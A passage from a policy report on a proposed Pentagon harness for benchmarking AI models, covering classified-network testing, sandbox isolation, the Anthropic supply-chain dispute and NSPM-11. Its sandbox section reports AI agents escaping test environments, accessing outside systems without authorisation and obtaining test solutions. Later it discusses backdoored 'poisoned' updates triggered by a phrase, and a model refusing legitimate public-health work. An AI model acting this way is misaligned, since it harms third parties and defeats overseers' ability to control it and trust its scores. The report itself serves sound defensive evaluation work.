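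Two recent simulations support testing the complete system. *MeshHeal* (2026) compared several ways to organise six cooperating agents when some of them were working badly. The accuracy of one existing design, AutoGen, fell from 79 to 42 per cent, while the researchers' own design stayed at about 83 or 84 per cent. Their design also used more than three times as many tokens as AutoGen, which might be too many for a unit with a small computer. *A Communication-Centric 6G-LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks* (2026) found that mission success in a simulated group of 30 vehicles fell from 85.2 to 79.4 per cent when the model's response time rose from 10 to 20 milliseconds. Few large language models respond nearly that fast, so the exact figures have little practical use, but a delay that would not matter for a fuel estimate could matter a great deal for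 vehicles that move together.

An accuracy score can also hide problems with old information. If the flood assistant lost its connection on Monday, it might still list Mill Bridge as open on Wednesday. Testers could check whether it shows how old its information is and whether it corrects the list once it reconnects.

A good local model may not always be available. A U.S. Army account of its work on command systems reports that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited storage and computing power, while "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Contracts can also prevent a unit from running a model locally. According to Washington Technology's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026), OpenAI ruled out fully autonomous weapons under its military contracts because they would require edge deployment, meaning a model that runs on or near the device.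 This implies that the contracts cover only cloud use. If so, a unit that relies on OpenAI's models would need another company's model as its backup.

### Moving tests onto classified networks

The harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped systems, and the same commercial model may well run on more than one of them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies describes plans to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon also made deals with several large technology companies for AI on classified networks, but Obis (2026) reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that it was unclear when the models would be available there.

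None of the press accounts describes how DIU expects testers to move software between these settings. The table shows what is typical of such networks.

| | Unclassified network | Classified cloud | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Available from the vendor, often on release day | A separate copy, installed after approval | Files that staff carry in after security checks |
| Harness updates | Direct download | Transfer through a controlled gateway | Files carried in, usually in batches |
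| AI grader | Any suitable commercial model | A model available in that cloud | A model that fits on the local machines |
| Records of failures | The vendor can often see them | Cleared vendor staff only | Cleared staff, usually on site |

On an air-gapped system, staff have to bring in everything the test needs, including the supporting software, the AI grader and the open models for baselines. If one component is missing, the test stops until somebody repeats the transfer and the security checks. An air-gapped office's model could easily be a version or two behind, so a test result from the unclassified network might be for a model the office doesn't have yet.

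Moving information out of a classified system is harder than moving it in. A transcript of a failed top secret task is likely to be top secret too, so the vendor's uncleared engineers can't read it to find the fault. Cleared staff could write an unclassified task that triggers the same error and send that to the vendor.

#### Why one model can score differently in each setting

The secure copy of a model, like copies from different commercial hosts, may be compressed or accept only shorter documents, and it may lack web search and other tools. An office with slow hardware might also turn off the model's reasoning, which could affect security as well as accuracy. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on at least one model, 30 per cent succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35 per cent without it.

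The tests may differ too. If a model scores 82 per cent on unclassified supply questions and 71 per cent on secret ones, the secret questions may be harder, or the AI grader on the secret network may be stricter. To separate these causes, testers could run the same unclassified questions in all three settings. They could also give both graders the same stored answers and compare the marks.

The common set needs to be large. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the unclassified copy alone is right on 20 and the air-gapped copy alone is right on 12. The unclassified copy leads by 4 ± 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the same rates of disagreement, the lead would be 4 ± 2.5 points, which is strong evidence that something about the air-gapped copy or its surroundings lowers the score. Unclassified questions are comparatively cheap to write, so a set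 of this size should be affordable.

### Keeping agents under test isolated

An agent can run programs, send messages and change files, and during red-teaming, testers use the harness to try to make it do these things harmfully. They therefore run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which they fill with invented files and dummy accounts. If a hijacked assistant emails the convoy plan to an outsider, the message should not leave the sandbox.

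In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had reached real systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The models obtained solutions to the test there, which would also have invalidated their scores.

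Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. In a review of 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left an internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out. The earliest incident happened in April. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

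UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most relevant case for the Pentagon, a hacking test at a government test site in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm. However, nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself, so AISI learned of the problem from its general security monitoring.

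All of these were hacking tests run with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. A fuel-planning test on a finished product is much less risky, but MYSTIC DEPOT's harness could run both kinds of test, so the government should isolate it well enough for the more dangerous kind.

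Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers that would suit a government site. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that each task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the limits. The prompt should state what the agent may and may not do, even though this may help the model recognise a test. A monitor should watch each run live and end it if the agent goes beyond those limits. UK AISI similarly decided that its testers must justify internet access each time.

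An air gap separates a classified network from the outside world, but an agent on the network may still be able to reach other computers there that hold real, sensitive files. The test machines therefore need their own barrier inside the network, with invented data and no connection to working systems. The live monitor has to run inside the classified network too, because the vendor can't watch from outside, and the logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. If a product normally uses web search, testers can supply a stored collection of pages instead.

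The Anthropic incidents also show why the contract should name the person who checks the connections. That person should also have the authority to stop testing. MYSTIC DEPOT could involve a harness supplier, a cloud provider, a model vendor and two government customers, so the same kind of misunderstanding could arise in many places. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under the new rules. A government site might also need to pause testing with a 30-day deployment deadline approaching.

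## Who would use the results, and who else tests AI for the government

Officials could use a MYSTIC DEPOT score when deciding whether to buy a model, approve it for a particular network, replace it or withdraw it. Each decision requires different information from the test.

| Decision | What the test should show | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | How the product compares with its rivals on the office's own tasks, and at what cost | Contract terms and data rights |
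| Approve for a network | How the copy on that network performs, including under attack | The security of the cloud and software around it |
| Replace | Whether the new model is at least nearly as good on every important task | The cost of retraining users and rebuilding connected software |
| Withdraw | Whether people would now do better without it | Who does the work the next morning |

A model can meet a minimum score by chance. Suppose a supply command accepts only models that score at least 80 per cent, and a model gets 164 of 200 questions right. Its score is 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 77 to 87, so its true ability could be below the minimum. The command should decide beforehand whether accepting a poor model is worse than rejecting a good one. For routine questions, it might accept any model that scores at least 80 per cent, but for questions about convoy fuel,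 it might require the whole interval to be above 80.

Withdrawing a model is harder than rejecting one because people already rely on it. An update might lower the flood assistant's recall from 95 to 85 per cent. If a duty officer working alone finds only 80 per cent of the contradictions, switching the assistant off could make the summaries worse. The headquarters might do better to restore the old version, if it still has a copy, or have the officer check every bridge by hand until the vendor fixes the fault.

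### Who has to act on a bad score

The main public documents do not give any official a clear duty to act on a bad score. DIU wants results that decision makers can act on, but the press accounts of its request don't identify those decision makers. Hegseth's January memorandum sets a deadline for deploying new models but no minimum score. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered testing and made commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI, but he did not state what should happen when a model fails a test.

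A buyer can still choose another vendor, and the people who run a network can refuse to install a model. But if the flood assistant failed a retest, the test team, the programme manager and the commander could each assume that another would switch it off. The government could prevent this by making one person responsible for each benchmark and deciding the response in advance, such as suspending the assistant within a day if its recall drops below 80 per cent.

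A Senate bill proposed by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require some AI vendors to report problems to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. The Pentagon would hear about problems sooner, but it would still have to decide whether to keep using the model.

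### Why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

Between June 2025 and September 2026, the Pentagon made all four kinds of decision about Anthropic's models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers most of this history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work, and in July CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

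That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

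Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but he refused to give a vendor a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. After it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, where he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the same case more mildly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor that reserves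 control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Test results apparently played no part in the decision, although the Pentagon had them. Before approving each new Claude model for operational use, the department and outside cloud providers tested its security and evaluated it independently of Anthropic. The evaluators used prompts that imitated real work and compared the answers with those of baseline models and people. DIU wants much the same from MYSTIC DEPOT. This description of the tests comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government also relied on it in court. Lin found nothing in the government's official record about these tests, or about why they would miss the hidden biases and gradual changes that Michael feared. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he banned it.

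### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts reached opposite results. The details of the appeals ruling come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
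| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

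The technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then focused on the danger that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The majority in Washington accepted that the risk lay in new versions, because Anthropic shapes each one through training and the Pentagon can't use old models forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, and that the next supplier would now have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

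The appeals ruling leaves the exclusion in force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

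### The move to other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. Early press reports put the number of companies at seven or eight. Vincent lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A benchmark could compare the models they offer, or the same model in two companies' clouds, but it could not rank all eight companies because some mainly supply chips or cloud computing.

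The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days from early March, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, the targeting system, had moved months earlier. Changing models in Maven is demanding. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

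Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because the leader in AI changes every month or even every week, and the Pentagon's one supplier might have fallen behind. His reasoning doesn't depend on who was right about Anthropic. A department with several suppliers can replace a poor model quickly, but it also has to compare models regularly. This makes a common test more useful than it was when Claude had no competitor on these networks.

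### What a common test could settle

To support the change, Michael said people working on Maven had told him they liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. A harness could check this by giving all three models the same tasks, timing them and hiding their names from the graders. Testers would have to choose the versions carefully, because users who compared a new ChatGPT with the Claude model they had used for months may just have noticed that newer models are better.

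A replacement does not have to beat the old model. Often it only has to be not much worse, and testers can set a limit in advance for how much worse it may be. In an invented trial with the flood benchmark's 200 contradictions, the old model finds 170 and its replacement 176. Both find 158, the old model alone finds 12 and the new one alone finds 18. The difference is

(18 − 12) / 200 = 3 points, with a 95 per cent interval of ± 5.4 points

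The trial does not show that the new model is better. But the lower end of the interval is −2.4 points, so if the headquarters can tolerate a loss of 5 points, it can switch with some confidence. The true interval is somewhat wider, because contradictions in the same packet are not independent. Someone should also read the 12 contradictions that only the old model found. If ten of them concern closed bridges, the convoy planners will be worse off even though the new model found more contradictions overall.

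A common test could also catch a model that refuses legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and worked with its partners to fix the problem. A benchmark of routine questions about disease would probably have revealed the refusals before anyone depended on the product.

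Some complaints about a model are really about the product around it. One US official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as access to an inbox and the ability to build agents. Changing the model would not add those features. Testers could tell the two causes apart with a harness that varies the model and the scaffold separately.

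The Pentagon needs a baseline for this comparison, so testers should store a model's answers, transcripts and scores before removing it. Trump's memorandum allows agencies to keep a contract for up to a year when they would otherwise have to terminate it, and it lists testing as a possible reason. This waiver would not by itself lift the separate supply chain exclusion of Anthropic.

### What it could not settle

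Both sides of the dispute made some claims that a test could check. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Testers could measure how often it misidentifies a target in simulations, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. If Claude chose the wrong target in 2 per cent of simulated attacks, Anthropic might consider this far too many, while a commander might point out that tired soldiers do worse. A score would help even less with surveillance, where the disagreement was about what the law should allow and who should decide.

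Testing is also weak protection against the poisoned update that the government described in court. If a fault appears at random in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 0.3 per cent, or one task in 330. A saboteur would choose when the fault appears. The model could behave perfectly until it read a particular phrase, and a tester who did not know the phrase could run a million ordinary tasks without finding the fault.

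This weakness applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao also called AI a "black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If this unpredictability justifies excluding a company the Pentagon distrusts, it also justifies testing updates from companies the Pentagon trusts, because their engineers can make mistakes and their models can be stolen and altered.

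### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. Trump based the new policy on adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must test and evaluate AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

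The memorandum defines all four qualities, and a harness could measure at least part of each:

| Quality | Definition, in short | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required under given conditions | Run the same tasks several times and count failures |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Repeat the tasks during attacks and network failures |
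| Steerability | People can shape its behaviour towards chosen objectives | Change the instructions and check that the results change with them |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | Order an agent to stop halfway through a job and time its response |

A benchmark is a poor way to enforce the ban on secret changes. If the model is a file on a government machine, staff can compute a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the one they recorded on delivery. This takes minutes and detects even tiny changes. Repeated benchmarking is more useful for a model on a vendor's servers, where the government can't inspect the file, though it could easily miss small changes.

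Several of the orders bear directly on testing. The dates below follow from the signing date.

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods for testing AI in national security | Secretary of war, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |
| A joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, with basic security practices | The same three officials | 3 October |
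| Faster buying of the latest models from several vendors | Secretary of war, director of national intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October |
| A start on sharing data and models between agencies | The same, plus the secretary of energy and the NSA director but without the other agency heads | 3 October |
| A plan for secure computing that includes an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |

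The NSA, part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government networks. Its director has a role in writing the standard methods, which are for the same two customers as the MYSTIC DEPOT harness, the Pentagon and ODNI. The company that builds the harness may therefore have to adapt it to methods that did not exist when DIU wrote the request. The officials must send the methods to the White House for review before publishing them "where appropriate", so the public may never see a finished version.

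NSPM-11 requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. That policy includes reliability, so an agency could perhaps use the clause against a company that kept delivering models that failed their tests, though one bad score would hardly count as a pattern. The clause more obviously fits companies that restrict how the government uses their products.

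### Is deployment outrunning testing?

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers to AI but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They write that it did not add matching testing infrastructure, staff or legal support after the May agreements. They consider it obsolete to test a model once and deploy it indefinitely, since generative models do many tasks and change constantly. They also argue that hurried evaluation can slow adoption, because users learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails.

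Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, but it dates from the spring of 2025 and the models tested are now several generations old. They also write that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the public text calls for deployment "without delay". The 30-day limit comes from Hegseth's January memorandum. Their complaint that Trump named no office for assurance is partly right. He named the officials who must write the test methods, but not an office to run the tests, and he made the test range depend on money from Congress.

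The evidence on staffing supports them more strongly. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office that oversees operational testing of weapons lost many of its staff in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the cuts streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Neither office necessarily tests language models, so this is indirect evidence of how many people can do so.

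Buying software to automate testing would reduce the work but not remove the shortage of staff. In an invented example, five suppliers each release a model every two months and the government tests each one on three networks, which makes 90 rounds of testing a year, or about one every four days. A harness could run the tests, but if one person needed three days after each round to read the failures on one benchmark, 20 benchmarks would take 5,400 working days a year, the work of about 25 people.

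The administration argues that delay also does harm. Trump argued in NSPM-11 that earlier governments had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and relied on single vendors while competitors kept developing military AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as a response to surging demand and promises responsible use. The Pentagon also moved CDAO, its AI office, under its technology chief in 2025. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has let the office act much more quickly, though some analysts had feared it would bury the office's work. The official who needs four hours for a 20-minute job is a good example of the harm from delay, although the figures are only one person's estimate.

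In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, take a more favourable view of the memorandum than Kane and Chaudhry do. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested leading models voluntarily. Nguyen sees an advantage in the national security agencies building their own means of testing and putting assurance into contracts. He includes independent evaluation and benchmarking among those means, although the memorandum's public text names neither. He also wants Congress to write the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

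Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the administration's policy has more in common with Biden's than the White House admits. He supports making commanders accountable but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. He also asks how the country benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company.

The two assessments are compatible, because Nguyen describes the system the memorandum could produce and Kane and Chaudhry describe the one that existed in August. For now, the evidence favours the critics on capacity. It would shift if the government published its test methods, funded the test range or showed that it had retested the new suppliers' models after updates. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status, so there is some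 reason to doubt that it met the October deadlines.

### Other testing efforts

MYSTIC DEPOT has several neighbours. Most of them gather information, write methods or test models whose makers volunteer.

| Effort | Purpose | Who tests | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency's request for information, early 2026 | To collect ideas for an AI testing capability | Nobody yet | No |
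| Executive Order 14409 | A voluntary federal programme for AI models | Government bodies, with a part for the NSA | No |
| NSPM-11's standard methods | Common testing across national security agencies | The public text names authors but no testers | On agencies, not directly on vendors |
| NSA partnerships under NSPM-11 | To secure leading AI technology, possibly with joint red-teaming | The NSA's AI Security Center with companies | No, companies must be willing |
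| DualChem | Judging by its name, to test chemistry knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, and Scale AI | A result does not bind the Pentagon |
| Scale AI's $500 million Pentagon contract | Commercial AI work for the department | Scale AI, where the work includes testing | On Scale AI as a supplier, not on the makers of other models |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | Oversight and assessment of AI models, in both committees' versions | Teams inside the Pentagon | A statute can bind the department |

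NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is also voluntary. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

The efforts overlap most in their methods. DIU, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the officials named in NSPM-11 have all looked for ways to test AI for defence or intelligence work, and CAISI already tests agents for some of the same weaknesses. Some duplication is useful, because a second team may find a fault the first missed. But if six agencies each write their own test of document summaries, they will take up the time of experts who could have written six different tests. The data and model exchanges in NSPM-11 could help if agencies also used them to share benchmarks.

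Scale AI worked on the Pentagon's benchmarking pilot in 2024, shares DualChem with CAISI and holds the large contract. This experience would make it a natural candidate to build a harness, but the government would have to guard against conflicts of interest and lock-in.

The tests differ more in purpose than in method. A test of dangerous chemistry knowledge helps the government judge what a criminal could do with a model, while a MYSTIC DEPOT benchmark should show what an officer can do with it. One model could do well at fuel planning and also give dangerous answers about chemistry. An office that saw only the fuel planning result might buy the model without the safeguards it needs. If it saw only the chemistry result, it might reject the model for a job that doesn't involve chemistry.

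The efforts also leave gaps. Only DIU's request, as the press reported it, centres its comparison on people working with AI. None of the public documents states whether an agency must accept another's test results. If the Defense Intelligence Agency found a serious fault in a model that the Army also used, it could warn the Army, but the Army might have to repeat the test on its own network before acting.
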